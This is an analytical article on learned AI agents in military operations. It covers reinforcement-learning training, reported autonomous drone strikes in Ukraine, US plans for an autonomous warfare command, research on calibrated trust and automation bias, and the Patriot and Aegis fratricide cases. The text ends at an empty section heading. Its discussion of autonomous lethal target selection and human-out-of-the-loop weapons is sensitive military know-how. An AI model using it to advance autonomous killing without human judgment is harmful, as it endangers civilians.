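# Trust, accountability and military doctrine when learned AI agents take part in operations

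## What are learned agents, and what part do they play in military operations today?

A learned agent is a system that chooses its actions by a rule acquired in training. Engineers build the training process and select the data, but nobody writes the rule, and usually nobody can work it out by inspecting the finished software. Armed forces have begun to use systems with learned parts to recommend targets and to steer drones through the final part of an attack. Several reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones that selected their targets with no human involved.

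These systems raise three connected problems. Soldiers must decide how far to trust an agent when they cannot look up how it will behave. Commanders must be able to justify the agent's actions and answer for them. The way the agent fights must also fit the written doctrine that the rest of the force follows, or at least depart from it in ways the people around it can cope with.

### Programmed and learned systems

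Weapons were autonomous long before they used machine learning. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomy in weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the algorithm, and the gun targets and hits them without further orders. The algorithm follows fixed rules, which are roughly of the form "if an object is closing on the ship above a certain speed and inside a certain range, fire." An engineer can print these rules out, and after a bad shot an investigator can find the condition that the object met.

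Weapons that no human supervises after launch are not new either. Horowitz also describes the radar-guided missile. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target fires the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile in flight, and the radar may turn out to be on the roof of a school.

A learned system gets its rule from training data. Horowitz's modern example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its software classifies each image as showing a Russian tank or not. If the image shows a tank, the munition attacks; otherwise, the software moves on to the next image. Engineers trained a neural network on a large set of labelled pictures instead of writing a definition of a tank. The training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers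 until its outputs matched the labels. The finished classifier can still be deterministic, as Horowitz notes, meaning that it always gives the same answer for the same picture. But its answer is hard to predict for a picture unlike any in the training set, and if it mistakes a tractor for a tank, engineers can't trace the error to a faulty line of code.

Even this munition is only partly learned. Its recognition of tanks comes from training, but an ordinary program runs the sequence of searching, matching and attacking. In a fully learned agent, the choice of action also comes from training. News reports about "AI drones" rarely make clear which kind they mean, and the difference affects what a commander can predict. When a fixed program uses a learned classifier, the main uncertainty is what the weapon will take for a target, while a learned policy adds uncertainty about where the weapon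 will go and what it will do on the way.

### How training produces an agent

In reinforcement learning, engineers give the agent no examples of correct behaviour. They give it a score, called the reward, and let it practise, nearly always in a simulator. The learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is called its policy. A typical training run goes as follows:

1. The simulator supplies an observation, such as camera images, position and remaining battery.
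2. The policy, which is close to random at the start, outputs an action.
3. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a reward.
4. After many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions from runs with a high total reward become more likely, and actions from poor runs less likely.
5. The cycle repeats, often millions of times, until the engineers freeze the policy and install it on the vehicle.

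The engineers are searching for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose a scout drone in training earns 10 points for each enemy vehicle it finds, and loses 1 point per minute of flight and 50 points if the enemy shoots it down. If it flies along the road, it finds an average of three vehicles in five minutes and the enemy shoots it down in one run out of five, so the road is worth 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 points per run. If it flies through the woods, it finds two vehicles in eight minutes and the enemy shoots it down in one run out of fifty, so the woods are worth 20 − 8 − 1 = 11. Training will push the policy towards the road, although nobody wrote an instruction about roads or woods. If the designer had set the penalty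 for a lost drone at 100, the road would be worth 5 points and the woods 10, and the same training would have produced a drone that flies through the woods.

Turning a language model into an agent takes more steps. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that usually apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or from automatic checks of whether a task was done correctly. The trained model still only produces text. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to tools through software that finds commands in the model's output, such as a search of a map database, runs them and adds the results to the text the model works from. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The agent's policy maps the text so far to the next piece of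 text.

Such agents suit staff work better than weapons. In a public dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, said that language models are not fit to run autonomous weapons. Horowitz thinks the company is probably right, and adds that the Pentagon was not using them that way or discussing doing so.

### Roles for the agent and for the human

A decision-support system recommends targets, plans or assessments to a human who decides. In a human-machine team, people and agents share a task and depend on each other's actions. The usual military form is crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which a piloted aircraft or crewed vehicle works alongside uncrewed ones. One example is the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly with fighters. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in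 Ukraine* (2026) that the programme's approach is to build legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the outset, with more autonomy in sensing and coordination, while humans still make the final decision to use force. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx meets this definition, but Horowitz counts the radar-guided missile as only semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular radar in mind.

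A second set of terms describes how much control a human has over the system. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and can stop the system, like the operator of a Phalanx with the algorithm switched on. A human out of the loop can neither approve actions nor stop the system after activation. The human's role depends on the situation as much as on the machine. A drone pilot may be in the loop for ten kilometres, then out of it for the last one because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

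Horowitz objects that nobody knows what people mean by the popular phrase "fully autonomous weapons." In reports from Ukraine, it generally refers to a weapon that makes the final choice of target with no human involved.

### One order down the chain of command

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which subordinates follow when the plan fails. For example, a brigade commander might order a battalion to take a bridge before dawn and keep it standing, with the intent that a supply column can cross in the morning.

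The battalion commander turns to doctrine, the written principles by which the force fights. Doctrine is authoritative, but officers apply it with judgement. For this kind of attack, it will call for one element to fire on the defenders while another moves, and for troops to hold both banks before they treat the bridge as secure. The commander therefore gives one company the near bank and sends another across a ford. Tactics, techniques and procedures sit below doctrine and are detailed methods for particular tasks, such as how a platoon wades a river at night or what signal marks its position for friendly mortars. A sergeant has drilled these methods and expects the next platoon to have drilled the same ones. Soldiers also receive rules of engagement with the plan. These are binding orders on when, where and against whom they may use force. Tonight the rules forbid fire into the village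 on the far bank unless fire comes from it.

The company commander finds the water at the ford too high and has no radio contact. She knows the purpose of her mission, so she leads her company to a railway crossing upstream without waiting for contact. Mission command allows this, because under it a superior gives subordinates the purpose and lets them choose the method within limits.

The law of armed conflict binds everyone in this chain, whatever the plan. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians,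 and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Mission command matters here because it already depends on commanders letting subordinates act out of their sight. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called it "a management of trust" at a US Army association symposium in 2019. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, drew two questions from that discussion: whether commanders can trust the advice that AI systems give them, and whether they can trust autonomous machines to pursue an objective the way people would. The second is harder than it looks because the company commander at the ford understood why the bridge had to stay standing, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has a reward, and the purpose affects its behaviour only as far as somebody has managed to express it as points or as limits on what the agent may do.

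### What is in use in late 2026

Recommending targets is an established military use of AI. Mako refers to AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and in the Iran war, and writes that under current US concepts AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets while a human decides whether to engage. This fits US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. How much judgment the human can exercise depends partly on how many recommendations arrive and how fast. Image recognition in such tools normally uses machine learning, but armed forces seldom publish enough to tell which parts of a given system are learned.

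Terminal guidance is also widely used. An operator chooses a target, and the drone holds its aim on it through the final approach, even when jamming cuts the link. Horowitz says some Ukrainian weapons carry a library of permitted targets for this purpose. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in June 2026 that both sides had already built terminal guidance into their systems, including fixed-wing drones, where it is technically harder (reported in Croatian by tportal in *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*). He said both armies were at an early stage of combat testing the next step, a model that selects the target and decides on the attack. Russian soldiers have posted videos in which coloured frames mark buildings and vehicles, but nobody has independently authenticated them. Terminal guidance need not involve learning, since software can follow a patch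 of pixels from one video frame to the next without training. A drone that matches what it sees against a target library probably does rely on learning.

The evidence thins out with the strikes in which no human is said to have chosen the final target. There are two main cases.

The earlier one dates from about mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut in a "Terminator mode", with no data link and no video, to attack whatever they found. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the losses were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The number of deaths was therefore inferred from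 the aftermath, and the whole account, which Kyiv has not confirmed, rests on one man in the drone business. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths as established, which is more than the published evidence supports. Kokhanovskyy says AI identified the targets, which makes a trained classifier likely, but he has not said publicly how the system was trained or what it could recognise.

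Ukraine's official position is also unclear. Mako reports that the country officially fields no system that selects and engages targets by itself, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would rule out the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones already carry. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which seems more plausible. It also reports that officials at the press event mentioned talks with defence companies about loosening the rules. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No one has reported deaths from those tests, but testing such systems in a war is not very different from fielding them.

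The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives the reasons Ukrainian officials and forensic experts call the drone autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data were not encrypted, so the experts could view stored images of the terrain, which help a drone stay on course. They could also view code that, by their account, showed what kinds of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack.

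Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The missing antenna and radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone, but they are equally consistent with a preset course to fixed coordinates. The case for autonomous target selection, and for learning, rests mainly on code that only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the hardware. The New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Other coverage adds little independent support because most of it relies on that one investigation. For example, Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* cites it for experts' view that these were the first deaths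 Russia inflicted without a human in the loop.

The drone's software is also thought to have played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. Its operators are believed to have sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software was to find the propane tanks, but it hit a nearby building and blew up next to people sheltering there. On this account, humans chose to attack a petrol station, training supplied at most the aim point, and the system did not choose three civilians as targets. A simpler guided weapon might have hit the same wall. Castellanos-Jankiewicz still has a point when he writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

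### The planned US command

The United States is preparing to use autonomous systems on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an interim effort, Project Agincourt, will spend a year preparing for the command under Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. They are to bring operators, engineers and companies together in short development cycles and move money and purchasing decisions closer to frontline units. Results from exercises and, where possible, combat will determine which systems to expand. The Pentagon also plans new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

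The command does not exist yet. Hegseth's memo calls for a pathway to it by 1 October 2027, and the National Law Review describes it as still a concept. The president can establish such a command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, but the four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee has put a similar command, with more limited powers over purchasing, into its draft defence bill for 2027. Without waiting for the command, the Army's acting secretary on 1 October ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous artillery and rocket fires, combat vehicles, breaching and reconnaissance systems, and crewed-uncrewed teaming.

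None of this establishes how much of these systems' behaviour will come from training, since a supply boat, for example, can follow a route by fixed rules. The plans do make the intended pace clear. In an open letter of 21 October, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they measure success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth listed doctrine among the things the robotic revolution will affect. Mako explains why doctrine may lag. Military institutions write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it for its service life, and they never planned for equipment that can do significantly more a week later because of a software update.

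### The bridge again

Suppose the company on its way to the bridge has six small drones with a learned policy, cleared to find and strike mortar crews on the far bank. Under the manual, such drones fly ahead of the lead platoon and east of the road, so the battalion's mortars are firing to the west. Jamming then cuts the drones' link. In the simulator, flying low over the village earned the most reward in conditions like these, so the drones turn west, where the mortars are firing.

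The company commander cannot see this. Nobody can read the drones' policy, so she knows where they will be only from the manual, and she can rely on them only as far as that knowledge goes. She lets the mortars keep firing and sends the platoon across. By dawn her company holds the bridge, two of the drones are missing, and a farm truck is burning at the edge of the village with two people dead beside it.

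The battalion commander asks her why she launched the drones. She has the settings from before the launch and a list of permitted target types, but no video. She can say that in eleven exercises the drones flew where the manual said they would. That was a good reason to trust them east of the road, but it does not apply to what they did over the village, where she did not know they would go. If the engineers had made the drones follow the manual, she could have given a better answer, but the mortar crew behind the village might still have been firing when her platoon was in the water.

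## When is trust in a machine teammate justified, and how do soldiers trust in practice?

Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. The company commander at the bridge relied on her drones on both sides of the road, but her trust was calibrated only on the east side, because she had no good reason to rely on them over the village.

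In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. A conference briefing from NDIA (2022), the US defence industry's association, uses their definition and names two errors, misuse (deferring to a machine when one shouldn't) and disuse (failing to use it when one should). Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had made these terms standard in 1997.

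Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, leads to misuse. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine's is better, leads to disuse.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior, and soldiers may rely on a system without trusting it if their orders require them to. Officers can also approve a system they do not trust, as Army War College professor Paul Lushenko warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023).

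### What calibration is worth

Suppose an agent on a scout vehicle labels other vehicles as hostile or harmless. It is right 90% of the time in open ground and 60% of the time in towns. The soldier who works with it is right 80% of the time in both, and half of all sightings happen in each setting. The soldier's accuracy depends on the rule she follows:

| Rule | Open ground | Towns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
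| Always accept the agent's label | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never accept it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accept it in open ground only | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A soldier who knows only that the agent is right 75% of the time on average would sensibly ignore it, and would lose five percentage points of accuracy by doing so. The average also depends on the mix of settings. If four out of five sightings happen in towns, a soldier who always accepts the label will be right only 66% of the time, even though the agent has not changed.

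The best rule requires the soldier to know which setting she is in. Suppose she misjudges the setting in a fraction *e* of cases. A mistake in open ground lowers her accuracy by 10 points and a mistake in a town lowers it by 20, so her average accuracy is 85 − 15*e*. If she is wrong about the setting more than a third of the time, she would do better to ignore the agent altogether.

A soldier can easily tell open ground from a town, but a learned classifier's mistakes may depend on other differences, such as snow on the roofs or a new pattern of camouflage. The soldier can see the snow but may have no reason to think it affects the label. The example also counts all mistakes as equal, whereas any commander would treat an attack on a school bus as worse than most other mistakes.

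### Four accounts of trust in a machine

On the simplest account, trusting a machine means expecting it to perform. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, also leave the machine's motives out of their account. Some philosophers object that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, so the word does not apply to something without intentions. Balis and O'Neill keep the word because it is in common use. The dispute matters little to a soldier, who needs to know what the machine will do. For her, the main weakness of the performance account is that a machine's record covers only the conditions in which its performance was recorded.

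Trust can also work like a contract, in which testers state the tasks and conditions they vouch for and soldiers rely on the system within those limits. In *The Devil You Know*, US naval officers Clark and McLemore (2019) come close to this view. They would trust an exhaustively tested weapon to complete narrow tasks that its testers had anticipated. They want trained military operators, not the companies that sell the systems, to be responsible for certifying the limits. Their example is a robotic aircraft that has learned to cross open sky but may put itself in danger in congested airspace.

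A contract gives a commander more than a record alone because other people have signed it. The signers are probably at fault if the system fails within the contract's limits, and the commander probably is if she used it outside them. But testers can only write down the limits they have found. At the bridge, a certificate covering flight with a working data link would have been accurate, but the commander would have been operating outside its terms as soon as the jamming began.

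Mission command offers a more ambitious model. US Army doctrine defines mutual trust as shared confidence among commanders, subordinates and partners that they are competent and can rely on one another. *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* (Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending this to AI teammates. It separates trust from trustworthiness, which it treats as something that others can observe in behaviour over time. In earlier Army research, recruits in basic training rated one another against short descriptions of conduct. The descriptions for duty ranged from "unprepared for upcoming tasks" to "efficiently accomplishes assigned tasks". The ratings were related to how much the recruits trusted each other. Diedrich and colleagues think soldiers could learn about an AI teammate from everyday experience in much the same way.

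They also ask whether the agent should trust the humans. An agent may recommend a radio site on the assumption that the team will reach it by a certain time, and if the team is late, the site may be a poor choice. Balis and O'Neill answer that at the current level of AI, trust runs only from the human to the machine. They seem to be right, since a planning tool can estimate whether a platoon will be late without trusting or distrusting it.

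The larger difficulty is that small observations reveal less about an agent than about a soldier. A recruit who follows the safety rules on a rifle range gives some evidence of how he will behave under fire, because he brings the same habits and values to both. An agent's good flying on the approach march is weak evidence of what it will do under jamming, because the policy may have learned the two situations from separate parts of its training, with nothing like a conscience to guide it in both.

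Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems should think of themselves as something like dog handlers rather than users. A dog handler cannot inspect the animal's reasons either, but he knows from long practice what it does well, what distracts it and when to keep it on the lead. If he lets it loose in a crowd, he is responsible for the result. Wood sees this clear line of responsibility as one of the comparison's main attractions.

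Wood also uses Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might reliably find and hit vehicles without accounting for the civilians next to them. Another, designed for restraint, might strike less often and so deserve less performance trust but more moral trust. Trust also depends on the mission, and peacekeepers could reasonably distrust the same lethal drone that a regular unit trusts in a war against another army.

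Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point. Two differences seem serious for learned agents. A dog changes slowly and in front of its handler, but a software update can replace a drone's policy overnight and make the handler's experience out of date. A single policy may also control a hundred drones that all make the same mistake at once, whereas one handler usually works with one dog.

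Even so, the handler account fits calibrated trust best, because it asks for detailed knowledge of how a particular system behaves in different settings. It also takes the most time, since every operator needs many hours with the agent and more after each update. A force that cannot spare those hours will have to rely on certified limits, which work only if soldiers notice when they have gone outside them.

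### Plans and forecasts

All four accounts assume that someone can eventually tell whether the agent performed well. A soldier can walk up to a vehicle to see whether it is a tank, but she cannot check a battle plan this way. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that measures of reliability therefore stop working when AI systems generate plans, predictions or assessments of enemy intentions. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

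Pfaff, a research director at the US Army War College, borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as the enemy's position, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery has no right answer, and the enemy's intent is closer to a mystery. For mysteries, Pfaff would replace reliability with "cognitive fit", a property of the whole group of people, software and procedures. Fit does not require success every time, and he compares it to a predator that needs to catch only enough prey to survive. In every decision cycle, the staff would check whether the group notices and organises the relevant information, whether its explanations are plausible and suited to the context, and whether it revises them when events don't match them.

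This argument is stronger for plans than for forecasts. If a tool repeatedly puts the chance of an artillery attack the next day at 70%, the staff can collect a hundred such forecasts and check whether attacks followed about seventy of them. They can't do this for rare events, or with an enemy who changes his habits once he sees that someone is predicting them. They can't do it for plans at all, because nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. But Pfaff gives no threshold at which a staff should conclude that fit has failed, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a bad plan as easily as for a good one.

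Pfaff also repeats a warning from John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera gives evidence for this loss of attention, finding that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But a more reliable system is more dangerous only if the share of failures people miss rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If one system fails in 10 cases out of 100 and an alert operator catches eight of the failures, two get through. If another fails once in 100 and a bored operator catches one failure in five, an average of 0.8 get through per 100 cases.

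### Experiments on automation bias

The largest military-themed experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries whether aircraft they were shown belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds in which some features of the aircraft were obscured and they had either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

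After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong went on to change their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores.

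These figures count changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure error. The 16% could reflect good judgement or stubbornness, but another result suggests that judgement played a part. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were in the right direction rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But few people scored at the very top of the scale for AI background, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

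Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

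| | West Point cadets, 2025 | Comparable public, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in the error analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

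When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues put the predicted rates at 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. They take this as a sign that military education can help, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also mostly men, and they took the test after three more years of public exposure to AI tools.

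The apparently equal rates of algorithm aversion are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds included AI advice, there would be about 524 rounds with advice, which is almost exactly the number they report. Only about half of those should have contained a contradiction. The published counts therefore seem to include people who kept an answer that the AI had confirmed, which is not aversion in the ordinary sense. The comparison of automation bias does not have this problem, because people could change to a wrong answer only if the AI had contradicted them.

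Perhaps the more useful finding is that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Cadets were also warier of AI in general, since more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. But the testing label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. The cadets adjusted their reliance to a claim about testing, as a contract account would require, and this will serve them well as officers only if the claims they receive are true.

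### What officers say they would trust

Surveys of serving officers measure attitudes to imagined systems. In October 2023, as he describes in *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), Lushenko surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw many of its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. Each read nine scenarios about a new AI-enhanced technology in a war with a major power and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The technology's use, results and oversight varied randomly and independently across the scenarios, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each from more than 800 ratings.

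Officers trusted the technology more when it had a nonlethal purpose, a human supervised it and it rarely misidentified targets. Trust dropped sharply for autonomous lethal strikes. It rose when the system spared civilians, protected friendly troops, contributed to the mission and was used under international oversight. One officer wanted precision above 95% from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Another would reject a system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers as it killed civilians.

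In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at US universities. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI, even when it misidentified more targets, particularly if it contributed the most to the mission. Both groups knew the AI's accuracy from the scenarios, so they may have disagreed about how many errors to accept for a successful mission rather than about how well the technology worked.

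Lushenko's later article, on AI advice for strategic decisions, reports much the same pattern, but from officers at the same two colleges in the same month, so it adds little independent confirmation. He also cites a separate study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed similar factors. These studies don't show what officers would do with a real system. An officer who asks for 95% precision in a survey may accept less during an attack, or may interfere with a more precise system so often that it loses its value.

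Research specifically on AI teammates is at an earlier stage. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 people with military command experience, all employees of the company that ran the study, for advice on building a simulated environment for later experiments. Five of the 12 answered "I don't know" or similar when asked how teams would work under the command concept the researchers had in mind. The survey was about how to do research, and 12 colleagues from one company could not represent the armed forces in any case. The paper also reproduces a 2021 schedule from the US National Academies that placed research on training for trust in human-AI teams six to ten years away.

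Researchers have begun to study trust with soldiers and actual equipment. Mezzacappa and colleagues, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, designed a questionnaire for AI weapon systems. Researchers accompanied soldiers on an exercise, recorded the problems the soldiers had with the systems, and rebuilt the terrain and controls in a virtual environment for experiments. This approach could eventually connect what soldiers say about trust with what they do, which surveys about hypothetical weapons cannot do.

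### Measuring trust in the cockpit

Researchers can also observe trust by using sensors to record what pilots do while software flies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made this a goal of its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019), the programme tested trust in dogfights because planners expected fighter pilots to work more like team captains, with drones flying alongside. A pilot who keeps checking on the drones has less attention for the rest of the battle.

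At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses. The researchers also wanted to track where the pilot's head was pointing, and they borrowed from self-driving cars the idea of measuring how far the vehicle travels before a human takes over. *Automating Flight Control* reports that the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out. The test pilot whose trust the researchers were measuring could therefore rely partly on the safety pilot, who presumably would not have carried out inputs that would crash the aircraft.

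Physiological signals are also ambiguous, since a racing heart may indicate distrust of the software or merely a hard turn. The contractor SoarTech modeled pilots' trust by combining these signals with records of how the pilots interacted with the system. Calibration also requires comparing that trust with what the dogfighting algorithms could do, which Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports was the next step.

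Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid meant to guide pilots' attention. Participants worked on combat tasks other than flying while the aircraft manoeuvred. They performed better, reported less mental workload and trusted the autonomy more with the aid than without it. But more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the system too little before. To show that the aid improved calibration, an experiment would have to make the autonomy worse in some conditions and check whether the pilots' trust fell.

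### Patriot and Aegis

Clark and McLemore describe how Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and targeted a third in less than two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army was operating the batteries in an automated mode that could fire without human action. On 23 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado over northern Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day, a battery targeted a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the Patriot's radar and disabled it. About a week and a half later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

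The Patriot did not use a learned policy, so the incidents are evidence about people and organisations, not about machine learning. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two fatal cases as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and established practice in the force favoured the automated settings. A soldier can follow such practice correctly and still rely too much on the machine, because the people who wrote the procedure trusted it too much. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that, with decision-support tools, better individual judgement won't solve the problem if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

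A system can seem reliable and still be dangerous when enemy missiles are rare compared with friendly flights. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly aircraft in 5,000 for a missile. If there are 20,000 friendly flights and the enemy fires 12 missiles, four of the software's 16 alarms will be for friendly aircraft. A crew that fired on every alarm would be wrong a quarter of the time, even though the software correctly identifies 99.98% of friendly flights. If the enemy fired 400 missiles instead, only about one alarm in a hundred would be for a friendly aircraft. How much a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on the numbers of friendly flights and enemy missiles as well as on the software's accuracy.

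After White's death the Army switched the batteries to manual firing, and Clark and McLemore write that this ended the incidents. The switch probably reduced the risk, but it was tested only briefly, because Baghdad fell about a week later. Clark and McLemore doubt that the Army could have made the switch against an enemy with more missiles. In such a war, waiting for a human to fire could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

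Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and directing a warship's weapons against them, is known for the opposite error. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, but the system's information was more accurate than the crew's beliefs. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter.

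The two services used different defaults. Patriot batteries in 2003 were set to fire unless someone intervened, so an inattentive crew could let a wrong launch happen. Navy crews tend to keep the firing decision until they need help, as with the Phalanx gun. This protects against that error, but a frightened crew can still overrule correct data. Training has to match the default. Patriot crews needed practice in doubting an alarm and stopping the launch, and the Vincennes crew needed practice in checking their fears against the display. These cases show that putting a human in charge of firing removes one source of error and leaves another, but they are too few to show which service had the safer record overall.

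### Do explanations help?

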